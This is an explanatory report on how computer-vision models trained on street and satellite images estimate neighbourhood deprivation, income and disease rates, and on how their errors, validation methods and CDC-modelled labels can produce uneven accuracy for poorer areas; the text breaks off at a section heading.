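# Algorithmic bias from neighbourhood images: how models trained on the built environment encode socioeconomic disparities

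## What pictures of a neighbourhood reveal, and what counts as bias

Computer models can estimate how rich, healthy or deprived an area is from pictures of it. The pictures are usually satellite images or street photographs taken by camera cars from companies such as Google and Baidu. Some models also use property records. Estimating from pictures works because the built environment (buildings, roads, sidewalks, parks and their condition) looks different in rich and poor places. For the same reason, a model meant to measure something else, such as heart disease, tends to pick up an area's socioeconomic status too, meaning its standing on income, education, employment and housing. The worry about algorithmic bias is that these estimates will be wrong in different ways for richer and poorer areas, or that officials will use them in ways that leave poorer areas further behind.

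Health agencies want the estimates anyway, because the alternatives are slow, costly and coarse. Censuses and large surveys are updated only every five to ten years, and China publishes official statistics for cities and townships but not for smaller areas (Li, Long and colleagues, *Measuring Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status from Sky and Street*, 2026). Measuring each person's environmental exposures would be prohibitively expensive in a large population, according to *Harnessing Geospatial Artificial Intelligence (GeoAI) for Environmental Epidemiology* (Iyer, Karasaki and colleagues, 2025).

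### From photograph to estimate

The Beijing project of Li and colleagues illustrates the whole procedure. A 2015 household survey had covered 418 of the 941 traffic analysis zones (small planning districts) in the centre of the city, and they wanted figures for the other 523. For each of the 7,892 residential compounds in the zones, they took 16 pictures from Baidu's street imagery, four views at each of four corner points, for a total of 126,272. They also cut out a satellite image of each compound.

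A neural network called ResNet-50 then turned each picture into image features, a long list of numbers that a second model can use. Other researchers had trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a huge collection of ordinary photographs, so it could already detect edges, textures and parts of objects when it was applied to the Beijing street images. The individual numbers have no predefined meaning, though one may be high where there is foliage and another where windows repeat. A pretrained network was necessary because 418 surveyed zones are far too few to train one from scratch.

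Averaging came next. The first number in a compound's list is the mean of the first numbers of its 16 pictures, the second is the mean of the second numbers, and so on. Li and colleagues averaged again over all the compounds in a zone, so that each zone ended up with one list for its streets and one for its appearance from above. For the surveyed zones they also had a label, the value a model is trained to predict: mean household income, say. If x̄₁, x̄₂ and so on stand for a zone's averaged features, the simplest form of the last step is

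estimate = b₀ + b₁x̄₁ + b₂x̄₂ + …

where the computer picks the weights b that bring the estimates as close as possible to the labels. Li and colleagues used a blend of three more flexible methods, but the job is the same. With the weights fixed, they put in the features of the 523 unsurveyed zones and read off the estimates.

The researchers tested the model by holding back a fifth of the surveyed zones at a time and predicting those from the rest. Its estimates of household income differed from the survey's figures by 8 percent on average. The survey had a sampling rate of only 1.36 percent, so its own figures were rough. The test covers only zones that the survey reached. Errors were larger at the edge of the city, where few zones had labels for training.

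Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Analysis of Built Environment Imagery and Neighborhood Obesity in US Cities*, applied much the same method to 14,413 US census tracts, the statistical areas of roughly 4,000 people that most American studies use. Their label was the share of adults with obesity in each tract, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates using a model based on survey data and the area's population mix. A model trained on such a label learns to reproduce another model's output, including its errors.

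An older variant replaces the anonymous features with named objects. Phan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Google Street View Derived Built Environment Indicators and Associations with State-Level Obesity*, labelled 18,700 pictures by hand for things like crosswalks and overhead wires, trained a network to recognise each one (with 85 to 93 percent accuracy), and ran the networks over 31 million images. An area's crosswalk score is the share of its pictures that contain a crosswalk, which a sceptic can check by looking at them. However, the researchers must decide beforehand which objects matter, whereas a model using anonymous features gives weight to any visual trait that goes with the label, whether the trait has something to do with health or is only a sign of money.

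### Why looks track status

In Beijing, façades contributed most to the income estimates, followed by building density. Greenery was associated with higher incomes. Stonework and trees cost money, which explains some of the link between a neighbourhood's appearance and its residents' status. In American cities, a good part of the link has historical causes.

Redlining is the refusal of mortgages or mortgage insurance to whole districts, in the US mainly those where Black people and immigrants lived. The name comes from maps on which the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a 1930s federal agency, graded each residential area from A ("best", in green) to D ("hazardous", in red). *Beyond redlining* gives the usual account, in which the maps covered 239 cities and guided investment, and lenders and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) systematically denied loans and insurance in the C and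 D areas.

Redlining grades from the 1930s still correlate with what street images show. In *Association of Neighborhood Racial and Ethnic Composition and Historical Redlining*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2023) compared tracts by grade, using indicators from 164 million Street View images. After adjusting for present-day income, education, home ownership and other conditions, the share of images with green space was 11 percentage points lower in former D tracts than in former A tracts. The share with dilapidated buildings was 3 points higher, and the share with buildings other than single-family homes was 18 points higher.

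The HOLC's maps probably did not cause those gaps. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) summarises research on more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The HOLC had made 90 percent of its loans before its mapping project began in 1935, and it lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their share of all homeowners. The FHA, which insured private mortgages, was the agency that excluded Black borrowers and inner-city districts, and it did so from its first day, using its own methods. In Baltimore the researchers found only 25 Black households with FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940. The FHA's maps no longer exist, which helps explain why researchers study the HOLC's instead.

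Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues calculate in *The HOLC Maps* that prejudice in drawing the maps accounts for at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the red zones. A D grade is therefore better read as a record of where disadvantage already existed by the late 1930s, in districts that then received little federal mortgage insurance, than as a cause of what today's photographs show. The distinction makes little difference for an image model, because the pattern is visible in the streets either way.

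Pictures of a neighbourhood also show what it has been given since, such as parks. *Neighborhood privilege and environmental conditions in urban parks* (Martin, Siu and colleagues, 2026) ranked tracts in the 24 most populous US urban areas by a combined measure of race and income. The share of land taken up by parks was 2.1 percentage points lower in the bottom quarter of tracts than in the top quarter, and in 14 of the 24 areas the parks in the bottom quarter were significantly hotter. In Columbus and Oklahoma City, however, the least privileged tracts had more parkland.

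Access to health care follows a similar pattern. Catalano, Woldesenbet and Pawlik (2025), in *Distribution of pharmacy deserts and its association with digital divide*, studied access to pharmacies, which in the US also give vaccinations and health screenings. Tracts where lenders today reject unusually many mortgage applications had 2.18 times the odds of being a "pharmacy desert". But only poor tracts could count as deserts, and lenders reject more applications in poor areas. When Catalano and colleagues defined deserts by distance alone, the ratio fell to 1.38, which is the safer number. *Pharmacy deserts and health inequities in St. Louis City* reports a starker contrast between low-income tracts, where 34.1 percent of block groups (subdivisions of a tract) were deserts, and high-income tracts, where 4.8 percent were. Income does not fully explain the pattern, because within the high-income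 tracts a third of the majority-Black block groups were deserts, compared with under 1 percent of the others.

Researchers disagree about how to measure access to food. Research reviewed in *The Relationship Between Food Environments and Health Outcomes* found that lower-income neighbourhoods have fewer supermarkets and more shops selling less nutritious food. The standard US measure of food access counts only how close people live to a supermarket. Xie (2025), in *Beyond supermarkets*, objects that this may misjudge areas where ethnic grocers supply much of the food. Closeness to a supermarket is a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one of interest because the two are correlated and the proxy is easier to obtain. A model trained on this proxy would give a low score to a street of good small grocers, even if the photographs showed them clearly.

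### Measuring accuracy

Five measures are common in this field, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Five invented tracts can illustrate this.

| Tract | Measured obesity rate (%) | Predicted rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 |
| B | 25 | 26 |
| C | 30 | 30 |
| D | 35 | 34 |
| E | 40 | 36 |

R² is the share of the variation between areas that the predictions account for. The squared errors add up to 16 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 16 = 34, and the squared differences between each tract's value and the average of 30 add up to 250. R² is therefore 1 − 34/250, or 0.86. A model that predicted 30 for every tract would score 0. Some papers use R² to mean the squared correlation between predicted and measured values, which is 0.98 here because it doesn't penalise predictions for bunching towards the middle. This bunching, called shrinkage, makes the worst-off tract look better than it is.

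Rank correlation compares only the order, not the amounts. The order in the table is perfect, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the model is 4 points off at both ends. If the model had ranked D above E, the correlation would be 0.9.

Sensitivity and precision matter when someone has to choose among tracts. Suppose 20 of a county's 100 tracts have high need, and a tool selects 25 tracts, including 15 of the high-need ones. Its sensitivity, the share of high-need tracts it selects, is 15/20, or 75 percent. Its precision, the share of selected tracts that have high need, is 15/25, or 60 percent. Selecting all 100 tracts would raise sensitivity to 100 percent but lower precision to 20 percent.

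Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates, overall or within each group. Suppose a model predicts 30 percent obesity for each of ten tracts with equal populations, and the actual rate across the ten is 30 percent. The model is well calibrated overall. But if the five richer tracts average 26 percent and the five poorer ones 34 percent, it is badly calibrated for both groups, and the overall rate doesn't show this because the errors cancel out.

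### What "bias" can mean

Warnings about bias are common in this field but often vague about the problem. In *The promise and peril of using visual AI to study cities*, Dizikes (2026) reports that the book *How AI Sees the City*, by four urban researchers, lists among the technology's dangers that AI systems may reinforce bias. The term "bias" covers at least three different situations, which call for different remedies. Two invented neighbourhoods, well-off Hillview and poor Millside, can illustrate all three. Each has 1,000 adults, and the true rate of diabetes is 6 percent in Hillview and 14 percent in Millside.

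If a model estimates 6 and 14 for the two places, its estimates reflect a real disparity. One can object to the disparity, but the model has no error to fix, and adjusting it until the two places looked alike would hide 80 people's illness.

Now imagine a model that estimates 6 and 11. Its error is uneven, because it is exactly right about Hillview and 3 points too low for Millside. The average error is only 1.5 points and hides this difference, so a single accuracy figure cannot settle whether a model is fair. Li and colleagues found the opposite error in their own model, which underestimated incomes in old inner-city zones beside Beijing's top primary schools, where well-off families accept plain buildings to get a school place. If the city paid subsidies wherever estimated income was lowest, some of the money would go to people who did not need it.

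A decision can widen the gap between neighbourhoods even when every estimate is right. Suppose the county has one diabetes prevention programme and sends it to Hillview, where it expects the best attendance because of the parks and good sidewalks. Hillview's diabetes rate drops from 6 to 5 percent while Millside's stays at 14, so the gap grows from 8 points to 9.

The decision rule also determines how much an uneven error matters. If the county funds the neighbourhood with the highest estimate, Millside still wins, 11 to 6, and the error does no harm. If it funds every neighbourhood at 12 percent or above, Millside gets nothing. (Demanding equal errors of every kind is no way out, since when true rates differ the usual fairness criteria generally conflict.)

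Telling a true disparity from an uneven error is harder in practice than in the example, because researchers usually don't know the true rates. The federal diabetes figures that Yang and colleagues used, for instance, estimate only diagnosed diabetes. If people in Millside see doctors less often, the label might be 11 percent when the true rate is 14 percent. A model that predicted 11 percent would then pass every test in the previous section.

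### Areas are not people

Everything so far concerns area averages, which do not describe each person in the area. Inferring individual characteristics from them is the ecological fallacy. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts the sociologist W. S. Robinson's classic example, in which US states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy, even though foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate.

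Robinson also showed why area totals cannot reveal how two traits are related among individuals. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* outlines his argument, which is that the same totals fit many different arrangements inside the area. Suppose 400 of Millside's 1,000 adults are poor and 140 have diabetes. All 140 might be among the poor, a rate of 35 percent for them and zero for everyone else. Or all 140 might be among the other 600 adults, a rate of 23 percent for them and zero for the poor. A model given only images of Millside's streets and its diabetes total cannot distinguish between these cases.

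The government ranks 33,755 small areas in England, each with about 1,500 residents, by deprivation. The notes to *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025) warn that many people in deprived areas are not deprived, that many deprived people live elsewhere, and that nobody should use the index to identify deprived people.

The same holds for a health programme that picks places. If the county offers treatment to every adult in Millside and to nobody in Hillview, it reaches 140 of the 200 people with diabetes in the two neighbourhoods and misses the 60 in Hillview. Choosing Millside therefore finds patients with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a precision of 14 percent, even though the map contains no errors.

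## Estimating deprivation from street photographs in English cities

England has official statistics for every small area, so researchers can test whether photographs can stand in for them. Suel, Polak and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social, environmental and health inequalities using deep learning and street imagery*, did this for London and then tried their London model in the urban areas around Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds.

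Two years earlier, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, had tried something similar in the United States using only cars. They collected 50 million Street View images from 200 cities. Their software detected 22 million vehicles and sorted them into 2,657 categories by make, model and year. They then fitted a simple model linking an area's mix of vehicles to income, education, race and voting. They trained it on places in counties whose names begin with A, B or C and tested it on 165 cities in the other counties. Across those cities, the correlation between estimated and surveyed values was 0.82 for household income and 0.54 for the share of people without a high school degree.

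Splitting by county name kept whole cities out of the training data, which matters a good deal. A weakness of these figures is that they only compare cities. A model that ranks Milwaukee and Tampa correctly can still be poor at telling their neighbourhoods apart. For voting, the correlation was 0.73 at city level but only 0.57 for precincts of about 1,000 people. Gebru and colleagues hoped to complement surveys. *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017), a paper from the same project, concludes more boldly, describing images "augmenting or supplanting" them.

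### Half a million pictures of London

Suel and colleagues downloaded 131,465 Street View panoramas, cut four pictures from each (525,860 in all) and matched them to 156,581 London postcodes. They did not look for cars or any other named object in the pictures. They gave each postcode the labels of the official small area around it. London has 4,838 of these areas, each with about 1,600 residents. The twelve labels came from the 2011 census, the 2015 indices of deprivation and the Greater London Authority's income estimates. For each label, the researchers sorted the areas into deciles, from 1 (worst-off) to 10 (best-off).

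The procedure resembled the one in Beijing, except that in the last step a small neural network combined the features of a postcode's four pictures into one score. The researchers trained a separate network for each outcome, averaged its scores over each area and converted the averages into deciles. They again held back a fifth of the data at a time for testing.

| Outcome | Correlation | Average error (deciles) | Areas within one decile (%) |
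|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 0.86 | 1.10 | 72 |
| Living environment deprivation | 0.86 | 1.11 | 71 |
| Overcrowding | 0.82 | 1.23 | 67 |
| Income deprivation | 0.81 | 1.30 | 65 |
| Low qualifications | 0.80 | 1.28 | 67 |
| Education deprivation | 0.80 | 1.33 | 64 |
| Health deprivation and disability | 0.79 | 1.41 | 61 |
| Employment deprivation | 0.77 | 1.43 | 62 |
| Unemployment | 0.76 | 1.48 | 59 |
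| Barriers to housing and services | 0.73 | 1.59 | 56 |
| Self-reported bad health | 0.66 | 1.76 | 53 |
| Crime | 0.57 | 2.02 | 47 |

Assigning deciles at random would give an average error of 3.3 deciles, and placing every area in the fifth decile would give one of 2.5. The income estimates are far more accurate than either method, while the crime estimates are only modestly better than guessing without pictures.

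The correlations also look more impressive than the equivalent R² values. Li and colleagues, comparing their Beijing results with earlier work, list the London study's R² as 66 to 86 percent, but those figures are evidently its correlations for self-reported health and income. The corresponding R² values are 44 and 74 percent.

### What the ordering means for health

The living environment index combines air quality, road accidents, housing in poor condition and homes without central heating. It does not simply track income. In London, scores are worst in the inner city, including the wealthy parts, and the index's average correlation with the other measures is only 0.28. The photographs therefore contain information about physical surroundings as well as income.

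The model predicted crime less accurately than the other outcomes. Suel and colleagues cite evidence that litter, graffiti and broken windows make people think an area is dangerous but are not associated with higher crime rates. A health service that used street images to find places with a lot of violence would mostly find places that look unsafe, whether or not they are violent.

The correlation was 0.79 for the official health index, which draws on early deaths, illness and hospital admissions, but 0.66 for the share of census respondents who called their own health bad or very bad. Suel and colleagues suggest that people's expectations of health vary with their social position, so people with the same condition rate their health differently in different places. Age may also contribute, since the census figure is a simple share of residents and rises where many old people live, which a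 street photograph does not show.

Even for the official index, the network was off by at least two deciles in 39 percent of areas. In London, those areas have about 3 million residents. The study also leaves open whether the pictures predict health at all once income is known. If a third neighbourhood were as poor as Millside but had a diabetes rate of 6 percent instead of 14, a model that had only learned what poverty looks like would still estimate 14 percent. It would be right about most places but wrong about the exceptions, where a health agency that already has income figures most needs help. The same doubt applies to image models trained directly on disease rates.

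For health purposes, the ordering supports using photographs to assess the surroundings themselves, for example to find bad housing, more than it supports using them to measure illness.

### Why random tests overstate accuracy

The London figures are probably too good. According to the methods section, the researchers held out a random fifth of the postcodes, not a fifth of the areas. An average London area has 32 postcodes, so about 26 would go into training and 6 into the test, all with the same label. To get those 6 right, the network only has to match their brickwork and trees to the other 26, and it can do this without having learned what deprivation looks like. Some of the pictures may even have been identical, because 156,581 postcodes shared 131,465 panoramas. (The results section speaks of areas not used in training, but a split by postcode would leave hardly any.)

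Holding out whole areas would solve the problem of shared labels, but test areas could still be next to training areas. Adjacent areas tend to have similar incomes and buildings, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation, so a model can score well by recognising the district and giving the test area its neighbours' value. Predictions from nearby labels can sometimes be more accurate than predictions from images, but they are impossible in a district with no labels.

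The usual remedy is to hold out large blocks of land. Suel, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal deep learning from satellite and street-level imagery*, returned to London, divided it into squares 3 km across and held out a quarter of the squares at a time. With street pictures alone, the average error for income was 1.54 deciles, 40 percent larger than in 2019. Errors rose less for overcrowding (from 1.23 to 1.45) and for the living environment (from 1.11 to 1.28). The data and the network differed slightly between the two studies, so the stricter test may not explain the whole increase, but 1.54 is the better estimate of the method's income error in an unfamiliar part of London.

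Adding a satellite image of each location brought the income error back down to 1.23 by supplying context that the street images lacked. In Hyde Park, for example, the model that used only street images rated the living environment as good from pictures taken among the trees, although the park is in central London and has worse air than a suburban park. Greenery in photographs can therefore mislead studies of pollution exposure by making a polluted place look healthy.

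Random splits inflate some scores much more than others. *CITYREP* (2026) compared eleven models in eight cities, including London, and found that random splits raised most scores and changed which models ranked highest. The inflation was largest for finely sampled quantities such as population and smallest for coarse ones such as economic output. But in *City landscape in sight* (2026), which predicts how people rate the views from windows, R² for how much they liked a view only fell from 0.758 with random splits to 0.748 with blocks. Those ratings describe the picture itself, whereas a deprivation decile describes 1,600 people, most of whom are not in view, so a model has more room to rely on location.

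Block tests can also underestimate a model's accuracy. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, review a long dispute among mapmakers about this. For one map of forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the test. Random splits make a model look too accurate when its training points are bunched together. But when the points are spread evenly over the region, block tests exaggerate its errors because they make it predict over longer distances than it will in use. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend matching the distances in the test to those in the intended use.

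That seems right, so a single model can need several tests. A random split may be fair for a Beijing zone with surveyed zones on every side. A zone on the edge of the city needs a harder test, and for a different city the only good test is to hold out a city.

### Taking the model to another city

In the 2019 study, Suel and colleagues also applied the London networks, unchanged, to cities held out of training. The average correlation was 0.68 in the West Midlands, 0.71 in Greater Manchester and 0.66 in West Yorkshire, compared with 0.77 in London. The average errors were between 1.59 and 1.75 deciles. These results are more informative than the London ones because shared labels or neighbouring streets could not have inflated them. They exclude mean income, one of the two outcomes the networks predicted best, because income estimates existed only for London. The researchers also calculated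 deciles separately for each city, so the test shows whether a model can rank areas within Leeds, but not whether it can detect that Leeds is poorer than London.

Retraining the London networks with 1 percent of the local images raised the correlations to between 0.74 and 0.78, about as good as training from scratch on local data. That sample covered about 500 postcodes per city, each with an official label. If the researchers drew them at random, the postcodes would fall in roughly 450 different areas, more than a quarter of all the areas in the West Midlands and a third of those in West Yorkshire. A city without small-area statistics would first have to survey several hundred neighbourhoods.

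Models are less accurate in cities they were not trained on, and their errors are larger for poor areas than for rich ones. In *Do poverty and wealth look the same the world over?*, Suel, Muller and colleagues (2023) used 7.2 million street images from 12 cities in five English-speaking countries, training a model on each city and applying it to the other eleven. The average error for income was 2.44 deciles in the richest tenth of areas and 2.69 in the poorest tenth. The gap was much wider for education, at 1.90 against 2.83. Within a single city, the errors for income were 1.10 and 1.26, a difference small enough to be chance.

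An area in the bottom decile can only be misjudged upwards, so an average error of 2.69 means the models placed these areas at about decile 3.7. A programme that used these estimates to target the bottom fifth would have missed many of the poorest areas. Shrinkage towards the middle does not explain the difference, since it should affect the richest areas just as strongly.

The researchers' explanation is that well-off people everywhere can choose similar surroundings, while poor people live in whatever housing the local market leaves them, which is often a tower block in London and Toronto but a low-density suburb in Atlanta. The model trained on Atlanta was off by 4.6 deciles for Toronto's poorest areas, which is no better than guessing. Suel and colleagues warn that anyone using such a model to allocate resources would need additional data to find where poor people live.

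### Satellite images against the census

In *Is a (satellite) image worth a thousand data points?*, Metzler, Fleischmann and Arribas-Bel (2026) tested how much pictures add for someone who already has other data, which none of the studies above did. They divided England into 1.38 million small hexagons and predicted air pollution and house prices in each. One model used 128 image features from free satellite pictures with 10-metre pixels. Another used 59 variables on population, workplaces, land cover and the layout of buildings, and a third used both sets. They then reran all three models with the hexagon's location added, given only as one of 26 large regions, and used the region alone as a baseline. The table gives R² for held-out patches of land.

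| Inputs | Air pollution | Air pollution, with region | House prices | House prices, with region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region only | – | 0.62 | – | 0.48 |
| Satellite images | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Census and land-use data | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The images were clearly better than the region baseline for estimating air pollution, and nearly as good as the census and land-use data. However, the pollution figures come from a government model on a 1 km grid, not from monitors. The image-only model also underestimated pollution along main roads, where accuracy matters a lot for health.

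House prices are the closer analogue of deprivation, and the satellite images predicted them poorly. A place's region alone, one of 26, was a better predictor (0.48) than its satellite image (0.37). The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 0.58 for image-only models, but the results show that this figure includes the region. Adding images to a model that already had the census data and the region made it slightly worse. Metzler and colleagues cannot tell whether the images are too coarse or the features fail to capture what is in them. Street photographs might do better, since they show façades, which mattered most for estimating income in Beijing.

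These figures are also averages over land rather than people. About 91 percent of the hexagons are countryside or its fringes, and only 0.2 percent are dense urban areas. Nearly every region appeared in both the training and test data, so the figures mostly measure how well the models predict for new places within regions they were trained on.

### Can images replace a census?

The English results suggest that images add little where good data exist. They could be more useful for updating the data between editions. England's deprivation index combines seven kinds of deprivation, from income to crime, but according to *Spatial similarity in socioeconomic data* (2026), the 2025 edition was the first since 2019, and a neighbourhood can change a lot in six years.

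However, none of the studies above tested whether a model can detect change. High accuracy in a single year is weak evidence that it can, because most poor areas stay poor. A model could rank areas well in both 2019 and 2025 while missing every place that had gentrified or declined. England has the data to test this properly by training a model on the 2019 index, using it to predict the 2025 index from new photographs, and scoring only how well it predicts the differences between the two.

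Image-based estimates are more useful where data are missing, but they are also much harder to check. Li and colleagues applied their Beijing model without retraining to 9,801 residential compounds in Shanghai, which has no comparable public survey. They could check only two of the model's eight indicators, using figures from a property website. The estimates of average floor area were about as accurate as in Beijing, with an error of 18 percent compared with 20 percent. For the share of housing that owners can trade freely, the error rose from 5 percent in Beijing to 16 percent in Shanghai.

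Both of those indicators describe buildings, which photographs show most directly. Nobody knows how accurate the Shanghai estimates of income or education are. The highest predicted incomes are in central districts such as Huangpu and Jing'an, as one would expect. In Beijing, predicted income also correlated strongly with residents' use of mobile data. Checks like these can rule out a nonsensical map, but they would not reveal an error like the one near Beijing's elite schools, where the map looks sensible overall but is badly wrong about particular neighbourhoods.

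Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AEF-Econ*, give some idea of how large the hidden errors could be. They used AlphaEarth, a ready-made set of satellite features, to predict 16 physical and social measures in 36 Chinese cities. R² was 0.30 in regions left out of training, and 0.16 when the test cities were in a different tier of the usual ranking of Chinese cities from the training cities. Adding population counts, night-time lights, business listings and other data raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.69. Part of that gain is circular, because some of the measures come from the same sources as the added data. The rest depends on inputs such as 438 million map records of shops and services, which places without census data may also lack.

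A city in that position still needs a survey, though it can be smaller than a census. The survey has to cover enough randomly chosen neighbourhoods to measure how large the errors in the image estimates are and whether they are larger for the poor.

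## Predicting heart disease and obesity from neighbourhood images

Most of the London networks learned to estimate deprivation, which is only a rough guide to illness. A research group centred on University Hospitals in Cleveland has trained models to predict disease rates instead. Its results look strong, but those rates were estimates rather than counts of cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had calculated them largely from the age, race and education of each area's residents, which changes what the results mean.

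### Heart disease in seven cities

*Artificial intelligence–based assessment of built environment from Google Street View* (Chen, Dazard and colleagues, 2024) predicted the share of adults with coronary heart disease in 789 census tracts from 530,000 Street View images, about 670 per tract. The tracts were in Cleveland, Detroit, Denver, Kansas City, Brownsville in Texas, Fremont in California and Bellevue in Washington State. The image features accounted for 63 percent of the variation in heart disease prevalence between tracts.

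For the preprint *Built Environment Features Obtained from Google Street View* (2023), Chen, Khalifa and colleagues laid a grid over each tract with points 100 metres apart and downloaded four pictures at each point. They used a network trained on more than 10 million pictures of scenes such as streets and swimming pools, which resemble street photographs more than ImageNet's pictures of objects do. They averaged the features from each tract's pictures into one list of 4,096. The best of six prediction methods was off by 1.11 percentage points on average.

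The researchers tested the model on randomly chosen tracts in the same seven cities, so its results, as in London, are probably better than they would be in a new city. The cardiologist Rohan Khera raised the same problem in an editorial accompanying the article, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study using Google Street View*.

The model's largest errors matter more than its average error. It underestimated a few extreme values in Detroit and Cleveland, mostly in tracts where the CDC's figure was above 12 percent. This shrinkage toward the average affects the tracts with the most disease, so a health department that funded every tract with a predicted rate of 12 percent or more would miss some of them.

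It is less clear how the images compare with ordinary census data, because the preprint's two comparisons gave opposite results. With a flexible prediction method, images alone had an average R² of 0.60, against 0.15 for age, sex, race, income and education. With a linear model, the census data fitted better than the images. The 0.15 is an unreliable measure of how well census data can predict, because the R² varied enormously between rounds of testing (the median was 0.36) and the CDC's figures are themselves calculated from several of the same variables. In both comparisons, images added something to census data, but Khera called the gain "somewhat modest".

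### Obesity in 94 cities

The group's obesity study is much larger. Chen and colleagues covered the 100 most populous US cities except for six in Florida that had no obesity figures. They used 670,860 street images, or about 47 per tract, and 94,498 satellite images. Obesity rates in the 14,413 tracts ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 percent.

The researchers extracted image features with ResNet-50, as in Beijing, which gave them 4,096 features per tract for each kind of image. A regression on all of these would mostly fit noise, so they used sparse partial least squares, which builds a small number of weighted combinations of features, chosen to vary with obesity, and drops features that contribute little. Using 70 percent of the tracts, they built 97 combinations for the street images and 71 for the satellite images.

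Next they fitted nine regression models with different sets of predictors. The demographic and economic predictors were median age, median household income and the shares of residents who were male, Black, Hispanic or without a high school education. The predictors also included three published deprivation indices, scores that each summarise an area's social conditions.

| Predictors | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
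|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.304 | 0.595 |
| Street images | 0.413 | 0.663 |
| Both kinds of image | 0.525 | 0.717 |
| Demographic and economic data | 0.572 | 0.901 |
| Demographic and economic data + images | 0.711 | 0.917 |
| Deprivation indices | 0.552 | 0.775 |
| Deprivation indices + images | 0.725 | 0.844 |
| Demographic and economic data + indices | 0.632 | 0.905 |
| Demographic and economic data + indices + images | 0.745 | 0.926 |

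Street images did better than satellite images, and the two together did better than either alone. But six ordinary census variables (0.572) did slightly better than the more than 760,000 images (0.525). The study's main claim is based on the last two rows, where adding images to all the other predictors raises marginal R² from 0.632 to 0.745, but conditional R² only from 0.905 to 0.926.

The two measures differ in how they treat cities. Suppose obesity averages 25 percent in one city and 35 percent in another, for reasons that none of the predictors capture. The regression can add a fixed correction for each city, minus 5 points for every tract in the first and plus 5 for every tract in the second. Writing V for the variation due to each part of the model, the definitions are

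marginal R² = V(predictors) / [V(predictors) + V(cities) + V(unexplained)]

conditional R² = [V(predictors) + V(cities)] / [V(predictors) + V(cities) + V(unexplained)]

Without images, then, the predictors account for 63.2 percent of the variation and the city corrections for 27.3 percent, which leaves 9.5 percent unexplained. With images, the three figures are 74.5, 18.1 and 7.4. Of the 11.3 points that the images add, 9.2 come from the city corrections and only 2.1 from variation that the model could not explain before. (The split is approximate, because the total variation is estimated separately for each model.)

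So the images mostly add information about which city a tract is in, or how that city differs from others. They appear to capture differences within cities only to a small extent, although Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in marginal R² as a sign that they do capture them. Removing roughly a fifth of the unexplained variation is a real improvement, but a health department comparing tracts in its own city would gain much less than the headline figure implies.

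Even this gain may be overstated. Chen and colleagues write that it was not merely due to model complexity, citing lower values of AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalise extra terms and for which lower is better. AIC fell from 17,949 to 16,984, but BIC, which has the heavier penalty, rose from 18,025 to 18,135 in the paper's table. BIC also rose when images were added to the census data alone or to the indices alone.

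The gap between the two scores depends on the number of observations, and its size implies that the researchers fitted these regressions to about 4,300 tracts, which matches the 30 percent they had set aside for testing. They derived the image combinations from other tracts but fitted the weights on those combinations to the test tracts. The R² values therefore measure how well the regressions fit the test tracts, not how well the model would predict tracts it had never used.

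### How the CDC calculates a tract's disease rate

Both studies took their labels from PLACES, a CDC dataset of health estimates modelled from a survey. The European Society of Cardiology's press release on the heart disease study said only that the researchers "collected data on rates" of the disease, so a reader could easily assume that someone had counted patients.

The survey is the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, which interviews more than 400,000 adults by telephone each year. Interviewers ask respondents for their weight and height, and whether a health professional has ever told them that they have angina or coronary heart disease. The sample is large enough for state estimates but averages only five or six people per census tract. According to *Linking Local-Level Chronic Disease and Social Vulnerability Measures to Inform Planning Efforts*, the survey is not designed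 to give direct estimates below state level.

The CDC gets around this by using the whole survey to learn which kinds of people tend to have a disease, then looking up how many of each kind live in a tract. Greenlund, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *PLACES*, set out the steps. First, the CDC fits a regression to the survey responses. For a person in a given county, it has the form

log-odds of disease = age + sex + race or ethnicity + education + county poverty + state effect + county effect

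where each term stands for a number that the regression estimates. There are 13 age bands, two sexes, eight racial or ethnic groups and four levels of education. County poverty is the share of the county's adults below 150 percent of the federal poverty line. The state and county effects allow for places where people report more or less disease than the other terms would predict.

Second, the CDC applies the regression to the census count for each block. The census divides residents into 208 groups by age, sex and race (13 × 2 × 8), and the regression estimates the probability that a person in each group has the disease. The census doesn't break these groups down by education, so the CDC assigns education levels using a statistical resampling method.

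Third, it multiplies each group's size by its probability, adds up the results and combines the blocks into tracts. If n is the number of people in a group and p their probability of disease, then

tract rate = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n₂₀₈p₂₀₈) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₂₀₈)

Finally, the CDC repeats the calculation 1,000 times with slightly different regression weights. The published rate is the average, and the spread gives a confidence interval.

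This is a sensible way to use a survey that is too small for local estimates. Greenlund and colleagues report strong correlations with direct survey results for states, counties and cities, but there is little to check the estimates against in smaller areas. The method also assumes that the link between demographics and health in the larger area holds in the smaller one. *The epidemiologic case for urban health* spells out this assumption and gives the example of a refugee settlement, where the health of the surrounding population may be a poor guide.

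Researchers use PLACES because they often have no alternative. *Heat and socioeconomic deprivation compound to drive coronary heart disease*, a study of Los Angeles, explains that direct measurements for tracts are not consistently available across the county. (A New York study of crosswalks, covered in the next section, uses the same labels.)

### Two tracts with different parks

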